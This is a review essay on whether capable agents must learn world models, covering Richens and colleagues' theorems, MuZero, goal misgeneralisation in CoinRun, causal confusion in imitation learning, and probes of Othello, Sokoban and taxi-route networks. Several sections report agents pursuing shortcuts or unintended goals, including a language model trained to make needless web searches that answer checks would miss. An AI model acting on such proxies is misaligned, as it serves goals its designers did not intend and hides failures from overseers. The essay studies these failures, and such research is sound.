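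The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to find out about changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that can cope without being told about changes could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge. This is correct but often doesn't apply. A forecaster who doesn't know how often the machine runs has to make the same prediction however often it runs, and so can't have low regret in every case. The theorem therefore applies mainly to agents that receive reliable information about changes. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

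### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ depends only on s and a, and never changes. The agent can always see the state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

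The simplest goals are to bring about one of a set of states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of such sub-goals to achieve in order. A composite goal consists of several lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

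The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. It has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. For example, if the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

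The theorem is that for any n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When the failure rate is low and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster than this, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

To obtain the estimates, Richens and colleagues offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30 per cent of the time and then swings shut. It has to do one of two things. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can press a red button and then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The robot has no influence over how often the door opens, so its only real choice is which button to press:

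| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green when k reaches 3, and 3 divided by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the wrong button if that button's chance of success is at least half the right button's. It can therefore press either button when k is 2 or 3, but not when k is 1 or 4, so its switching point gives an estimate somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

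Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push and its result are separate sub-goals and pressing the button is another. More pushes give a finer scale. The theorem gets around the problem of thresholds because a long series of pushes provides many thresholds.

### How accurate the model has to be

The formula gives these limits on the error:

| True probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
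|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

An agent that succeeds half as often as it could still needs a fairly good estimate of a common transition's probability. If its goals are long enough, an agent that succeeds only 1 per cent as often as it could needs an estimate as good as a perfect agent's at depth 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must have learned a highly accurate model to achieve long goals, even with a high failure rate. The failure rate applies to each goal separately, so the agent can't make up for hopeless performance on one goal by doing well on the others, which makes the result less surprising.

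But when the true probability of a transition is only 0.001, the limit on the error is more than four times that probability. At depth 101 the robot pushes the door 50 times, and a perfect robot will bet that the door never opens whenever the chance of it opening on each push is below about 1.4 per cent. It therefore makes the same choices for a door that opens once in a thousand pushes as for a locked one. A different goal might distinguish the two doors. If the environment contains a fair coin, the robot could have to choose between betting that the door opens on a single push and betting on ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An imperfect agent with a failure rate of 0.01 can also overlook any danger that spoils fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

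Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent always picks the best action for reaching a desired state in the next step, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so every pattern of choices is compatible with every possible value of a given probability. Okasha's animal, choosing between climbing and fleeing, was in a similar position.

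Long goals matter in this proof because they let an observer compare a single probability with many different odds. The proof doesn't show that planning ahead is what requires a world model, because the robot at the door hardly plans, making one choice at the beginning and then repeating itself.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained agents on records of random behaviour ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They queried the agents with goals of various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

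With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with the estimates. The method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It provides no evidence that an agent trained only by reward would form a model.

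The results also suggest that the method can recover false beliefs. For agents trained on 500 steps, making the goals 60 times longer reduced the average error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The longer goals probably showed more exactly what the agent had learned, which was itself inaccurate. Richens and colleagues prove something close to this, that if an agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, the method returns that model, whether or not it is true. The main theorem guarantees accuracy only because it requires the agent to succeed in the real environment.

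### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the state of the world. For an agent that may act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the buttons by tossing a coin, which would always give it at least half of the best chance of success, and its choice would reveal nothing. The limits on the error are also looser. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and no failures, the limit rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

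Cifuentes also found a more efficient set of questions for agents that don't act at random. Each goal offers only two lists, one in which the door opens on all r pushes and one in which it stays shut on all s pushes. With our door, a perfect robot would bet on three failures in a row (34 per cent) over one success (30 per cent), but on one success over four failures in a row (24 per cent). Those two choices alone show that the probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent therefore doesn't have to be competent at an astronomical number of goals for its policy to determine an accurate model.

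The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. In the proof, such an agent makes its first choice and then moves at random. Because it has unlimited time, it will eventually take the right action in the right state as often as the goal requires, even though it can't tell when it has achieved the goal.

Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states rather than to what the agent observes. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent to which every state looked the same could succeed without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be the best way to achieve the goals. Animals and most AI systems have limited time, so the extension applies to fewer real agents than its title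 suggests.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The reference to true states also matters for the dispute about perception. Richens and colleagues start with a list of the world's states and assume that the agent understands goals stated in terms of them. Hoffman asks whether selection would produce an agent whose categories correspond to those states at all. A creature that saw too much salt and too little salt as the same could not understand the goal "make the water very salty". The theorem shows how well a general agent must predict changes among states it already distinguishes, but not whether it distinguishes the right ones.

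Selection also usually requires much less than competence at every goal. The goals in the theorem involve every state and every action, so every transition probability matters to some goal. A real animal or AI system faces a limited range of tasks, so the argument gives reason to expect accuracy only about the transitions that those tasks depend on.

The theorem also assumes that no mistake is irreversible, since the agent can always get back to where it was. The robot can push its door 50 times because nothing that happens at the door can stop it from pushing again. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might explain how general intelligence arose in nature, because animals that risk death have to get such tasks right without practice. But death is irreversible, so it violates the theorem's assumption.

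The assumption that the world never changes limits the kind of model the agent needs. Transition probabilities specify how likely each combination of air pressure and barometer reading is at the next step, but generally not whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. An agent could therefore pursue any goal perfectly in an undisturbed world and still be misled when the barometer jams. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

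### From a policy to a belief

If an agent meets all these conditions, someone who could give it enough goals and watch its choices could work out an accurate world model from them. It doesn't follow that the agent stores or consults that model. An ecologist could estimate the chance of a wet year from the proportions in which a desert plant's seeds develop, though no seed represents that chance.

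The robot at the door could similarly use a table that lists the right button for each value of k from 0 to 10. The table implies that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36, but it contains no probabilities, and the robot never calculates one. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out, the theorems treat an agent as a mapping from a known task or change to a policy, and an observer recovers the model by querying that mapping with different inputs. An agent that only ever pursues one goal never has to respond to most of those queries.

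The best reply is that a table would be far too big. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could list the right action for all of them. The environment in the experiments, however, has at most 500 transition probabilities above zero. An agent with limited memory that succeeded at every goal would have to compress its knowledge, and storing those probabilities would be a compact way to do so. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to contain something like a model. But it is an additional argument about memory, and it is weaker for agents competent at only a modest range of goals.

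Learning would be a better test of belief than success in a fixed environment. Suppose someone oils the door so that it opens 70 per cent of the time. A robot that stores the probability can revise that one number and so change its choices for many goals, while a robot with a table has to correct the entries separately. In that respect, only the first robot has what McKay and Dennett would recognise as a belief, a single state that guides action in combination with whatever goal the agent has. The theorem provides no way to distinguish the two robots, because it assumes that the door never changes.

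A stored model could also be wrong even when the extracted one is right. If the true probability of an event were 0.3, a robot that stored 0.6 and halved it before every choice would press the same buttons as a robot that stored 0.3. An observer judging by their choices would credit both with an accurate model.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Yet they conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning no way to build one that avoids learning a world model. They are right that such an agent has to absorb the information in a model, but this doesn't settle whether it has to contain a part that makes predictions. People use "world model" to mean either the information or the predictive part. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for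 Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

Theorems about memory are more closely related to belief, because they concern what an agent must remember. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents its results as complementing earlier ones, which it describes as assuming strong competence and a fully visible world. It proves that if an agent predicts the results of actions well on average, its memory must distinguish situations whose likely futures differ enough to matter. Like ecological veridicality, this specifies which distinctions an agent needs but not how it must represent them. The tasks are predictions, so the result doesn't show that an agent with other goals would need to predict.

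Researchers look inside trained networks with probes, which are simple programs trained to read facts about the world from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues note that probes might find knowledge that their own method would miss, such as an accurate world model in an agent that plans badly.

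## Reward-only models and shortcuts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent according to the reward it collects, so it does not push the agent to correct a false prediction that doesn't reduce that reward. The prediction may be about an action the agent never takes. Or two things may always occur together in training, so the agent earns the same reward whichever one it relies on.

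### Models that predict only value

The usual way to train a world model is to make it predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn only what it needs for planning. That is mainly the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. An agent can calculate values by starting from a guess v and repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

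T v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that the agent's policy picks in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same update in every state for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose a ski lift always stops at the middle station, but a skier's model predicts that it is equally likely to go to the bottom or the top. If the bottom, middle and top are worth 0, 5 and 10, the true model and the false one both give the ride an expected value of 5, so the skier will make the same plans with either. On a day when fog makes the top worthless, the true model still gives 5 but the false one gives 0. A skier who has to plan for both kinds of day therefore can't use the false model.

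Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies or value functions can only remove models from the acceptable set, and that the true model always stays in it. For example, with 20 states and five actions, a model contains 2,000 transition probabilities. Under five sufficiently different policies, each new value function supplies up to 100 equations that these probabilities must satisfy, and 20 independent functions leave only the true model. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones removes no models, so a thousand similar tasks may narrow down the models no better than a few different ones. Dalla Riva's result about which states an animal's tasks separate is similar.

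Grimm and colleagues consider it an advantage that a model is free to be wrong. They show that when no available model is perfect, the one that best predicts the data may give wrong values even though another available model would give the right ones. Alice, who judged models of a coin by her earnings, was in this position. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise recommends the principle because it lets a model leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

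### What MuZero's model gets wrong

DeepMind's program MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and also learned to play Atari games. It searches through possible moves using a model it has learned, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the real rules. MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how each move will change them. It uses those numbers to predict the next reward, the value of the position and its own choice of move. Training corrects these three predictions, but doesn't require the numbers to match anything on the board.

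*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately such a model predicts rewards. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence produced.

The models were very accurate one or two steps ahead when the agents followed their usual policies, but the errors grew with every further step. The models therefore weren't fully value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their training data, and they were worse for other policies. He and colleagues ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, and found that the error rose steadily as the likelihood fell. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training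 were also very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

MuZero succeeds anyway because a learned policy steers its search towards moves the agent would probably make, which are the moves its model predicts best. He et al. removed this guidance and let the agents plan with the model alone. With the pole, the agents did much worse than the same search using the true rules. With the spacecraft and in Breakout, they failed completely. The model's errors therefore reduce reward only slightly when the policy guides the search, but they limit how far the agent can improve by planning, since the search won't find a better strategy if the model undervalues it.

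This doesn't show that training on value alone is the cause, because any model is likely to be worse at predicting the results of actions it has rarely seen. He and colleagues suspect that models trained to reproduce what the agent sees would generalise better from little data, but they didn't compare the two kinds of model.

### From a coincidence to a shortcut

MuZero's errors mostly concern actions it doesn't take, but an agent can also rely on a shortcut for every action it does take. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the correlation between the heights of the ball and the paddle as almost perfect. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle can return the ball as reliably as one that watches the ball, so the score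 is no basis for preferring either method. But if the opponent moves differently, the agent watching the paddle will miss.

Quentin Delfosse and co-workers had earlier found that trained agents do use the paddle. A common inspection method, which highlights the parts of the picture that influence a network's choice, had not revealed this. It highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to attend to everything it should.

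### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

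Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage because it uses its skills to pursue that goal.

The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. When 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents missed it far less often.

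Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Choosing the gem is a mistake only relative to what the designers wanted, because training had not established whether colour or shape mattered.

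In another game, the agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth having. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were already carrying.

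### The brake light

Some correlations depend on who is acting. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied programs that learn by copying an expert instead of by reward. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that can see the dashboard learns to predict the expert's braking from the light. When it drives by itself, it doesn't start braking, because it relies on a light that only braking turns on.

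De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by showing programs the expert's previous action, which is a good clue to the next one because experts often repeat actions. The programs learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly with or without the clue. But those with it needed many more demonstrations to do the task well, or never managed it. In Pong, they predicted the expert better than programs without the clue but played worse.

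Dequan Wang and co-workers found a similar result in driving experiments, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A program given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, although both numbers varied widely).

De Haan and colleagues fixed this by letting the programs act. They trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the real task, and kept those that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to find that the network should ignore the previous action. Similarly, an agent that learned to drive by reward would soon stop waiting for the brake light, because waiting would make it crash. Training by reward corrects an agent's reliance on coincidences that its own actions break, but not on coincidences in the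 environment, such as a coin that is always next to a wall.

Imitation learning still has this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions, including driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and notes that each has needed its own fix. In the case it analyses, copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

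### Newer agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by making games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and more than 120 people had practised for 10 to 15 minutes each. In the 15 games where they compared the two, people did better on 13 of the altered versions and worse on two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on ten, and the others lost more.

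These losses don't all show that the agents relied on shortcuts. A network that has seen only one set of colours may fail to recognise a recoloured object, which would be a failure of capability. Better evidence comes from agents that receive a list of objects and their positions. Changes of colour barely affected these agents, but most changes to how the game works still affected them. The title is also too strong. Each agent had seen only one game, whereas the people had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and stationary cars, and IMPALA's average score on the altered games was still above the human level.

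Language models trained by reinforcement learning pick up shortcuts too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. It could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions, which the model usually answered by searching. Then they put the tag on maths problems, where searching doesn't help, and measured how often the model searched:

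| Tag | Harder maths, without tag | Harder maths, with tag | Easier maths, without tag | Easier maths, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Instruction on answer format | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| The word "reference" | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

Before training, the tags had almost no effect. After training, the model searched on two in five of the easier problems when given the web-index label, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. Anyone who checked only the answers could easily have missed the shortcut.

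Yang and colleagues then subtracted half a point for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The needless searches almost disappeared, which fits the idea that they had persisted because they carried no penalty. But the published results for this version cover only maths, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a search was necessary.

A similar tag on the maths problems didn't make the model run code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts form only around skills an agent has learned well, since the model improved a lot at factual questions but hardly at all at maths. If so, more capable agents could be more prone to shortcuts. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and each condition had one training run, so the evidence for such a general claim is weak.

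### A false belief or an unintended goal

The CoinRun agent's failure could be explained in three ways. Its goal may be to reach the end of the level, in which case it need not believe anything false. Its goal may be to get the coin, and it may believe that coins are always at the end. Or its goal may be reward, and it may believe that touching the end wall produces reward. Agents of all three kinds would behave identically in training.

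The second description is the least plausible, because the coin is often clearly visible when the agent runs past it. An agent that wanted the coin and could recognise it would take it wherever it was.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different things. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Such an estimate is a prediction, and on the test levels it was false. But the actor doesn't use the estimate when it plays, so the estimate is not a belief in McKay and Dennett's sense, which requires a belief to guide action.

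The actor had learned something simpler. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had been trying to reach the place the critic valued most.

The question of whether the actor itself has a false belief may have no answer. People can often tell a belief from a goal by presenting new evidence. Someone who wants the coin will change direction on learning that it is elsewhere, while someone who wants to reach the wall won't. The CoinRun actor has no memory, and its parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can't learn from new evidence. It also has only one task, and the method Richens and colleagues used to recover a world model from behaviour needs an agent that can pursue many goals. If an agent went to the wall when told to get the coin but carried out other instructions correctly,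 a false belief about coins would explain this much better than a fixed desire to reach the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the test correctly classified an agent that kept going to the goal's old location as pursuing a goal, and an agent that wandered about as not pursuing one. But the test assumes that the agent knows its surroundings. If an agent wanted to reach the goal but falsely believed it was still in the old location, the test would classify the agent as wanting to reach the old location.

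Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to work out the beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It correctly predicts the results of both for the patients it has seen:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Good outcome with A | Good outcome with B |
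|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2/5 | 1/2 | All |
| Poor | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Treatment B works for 60 per cent of patients overall and A for 40 per cent, so the system prescribes B. Suppose all the patients then start taking another drug that gives them good blood pressure. The table doesn't show how patients with naturally poor blood pressure would respond to A or B once the drug had improved it. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the table exactly. In one, B would now work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The system could have learned either model, so nobody could tell from its past prescriptions which treatment it would now prescribe.

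They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in training. If nearly all the patients had had good blood pressure to begin with, an observer could mostly tell from the old records what the system would do.

The difference between a false belief and an unintended goal matters when correcting the agent. More information would help an agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about where to find it, whereas it would only make an agent whose goal was the wall better at reaching the wall.

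### What varied training cures

Occasionally breaking the coincidence during training may not be enough to fix the problem, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse can earn up to 1 point per maze by finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training never reaches perfection, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop with this mouse. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which rules are easiest for a network to learn.

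Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in three simple maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the shortcut led to different behaviour. In two of the games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept following the shortcut until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to stop them from following it.

They recommend choosing levels by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that keeps selecting high-regret levels will therefore give the mouse more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if an agent can see which level it is in, and its worst-case regret is within some small amount of the lowest achievable, then its average score on any mixture of the levels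 is within that same amount of the best possible.

In the experiments, the strongest version of this method worked even when only one training level in 100,000 broke the coincidence. But that version used the exact best score for each level, which a separate algorithm had calculated. When the method estimated the best score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests. Agents had rarely scored well on the unusual levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low to show that the agents were doing badly. MuZero's model has a similar weakness, since it also learns mainly from what the agent has already done.

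Training doesn't always have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, however, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

There is no general rule for how much variation is enough. In CoinRun, varying 2 per cent of levels was enough. In the experiments on needless searches, the tag still had a clear effect when 20 per cent of the tagged questions were maths problems, but the effect disappeared at 30 per cent. Variation discourages a shortcut only if following the shortcut then reduces reward. This probably explains the difference, because an agent that misses the coin loses all its reward for that level, while an agent that searches needlessly usually loses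 none.

Variation also can't help if the shortcut and the intended goal coincide in every available level. When no training level separated the two, the regret-based methods worked only if the program that edited the levels could create one that did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in these rare cases, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

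*CoinRun* (2023) tried to do without that assumption. Its agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward in those levels, and learned to go for the coin. Nobody had to tell the agent which goal was right, but it did need access to levels where the coin and the right-hand end were in different places.

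## What has been found inside trained networks

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits several accounts of what it believed and wanted. Researchers can sometimes choose between such accounts by examining a network's internal activity. They have found that some networks contain accurate internal models, while others perform nearly perfectly without a coherent one.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

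As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. These are the numbers that a probe reads. To find out whether a game-playing network keeps track of which squares are empty, for example, a researcher records its activations in thousands of positions and labels each record with the right answer. She trains a probe on some of the records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

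w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is an equally long list of weights. The probe multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest score.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network represents and uses the fact. The probe may be computing the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and compare the results. The activations may also contain information that the network never uses, just as the wear on a car's tyres reveals roughly how far the car has driven, although nothing in the car uses the wear to measure distance.

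Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. A researcher can add w_k to g, so that the activations stand for answer k while the input stays the same. If the network then behaves as if k were true, it was probably using that information. Because any large change may disrupt a network, researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random numbers of similar size.

### A board that nobody showed the network

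In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to continue lists of Othello moves without seeing a board. Its moves were nearly always legal. Linear probes recovered the board position poorly from the network's activations, but nonlinear probes recovered it accurately. By changing the activations to represent a different position, the researchers could sometimes make the network predict moves that were legal in that position.

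The linear probes did badly because the researchers had trained them to find black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and linear probes worked. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next. To recover the disc's color, a probe would have to combine this label with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Researchers could also make the network treat an empty square as occupied by adding one list of numbers, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that this was enough to change the predicted moves. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a fact, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong categories.

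Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models. They used an unsupervised method to match the models' internal features to the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board state even from a network with a single layer. Such a network can hardly replay a whole game disc by disc, so it probably estimates the board from simpler regularities, which may fail in unusual games.

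### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained by reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's designers didn't give it a world model.

The agent has 32 activations for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the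 agent stand still for five steps before starting, these routes better predicted what it eventually did.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted how often the agent then solved the level the long way:

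| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent therefore uses these activations to choose its actions. But they represent its own future moves, which are a plan rather than a belief about how the world works. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something closer to such a belief in a similar Sokoban network. The connections between its plan activations encode how each action changes a position. The network uses these connections to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it suppresses routes that run into obstacles. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model.

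This evidence goes beyond the theorems on world models, which show that an observer could extract a model from a competent agent's choices but not that the agent uses one. However, Sokoban is a favourable case because the game is fully visible and has no chance events, and because the designers had arranged the agent's activations in a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

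### Taxi routes without a coherent map

A network that makes only legal moves may have learned very little about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

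Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks to predict the next turn in a list of directions that began with the trip's start and destination. One network learned from the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from routes that would be fastest if traffic slowed some streets. A third learned from random wanderings.

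The networks' next turns were legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the destination is the same, then the same onward routes should be possible from there. They also tested how well the networks coped with detours, by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one:

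| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection correctly | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same onward routes from the same place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The probes missed the problem because they could identify the current intersection without showing how the network represented its connections to other intersections. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's directions. Even the third network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then added errors to true routes at that network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just occasional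 mistakes made with a correct map.

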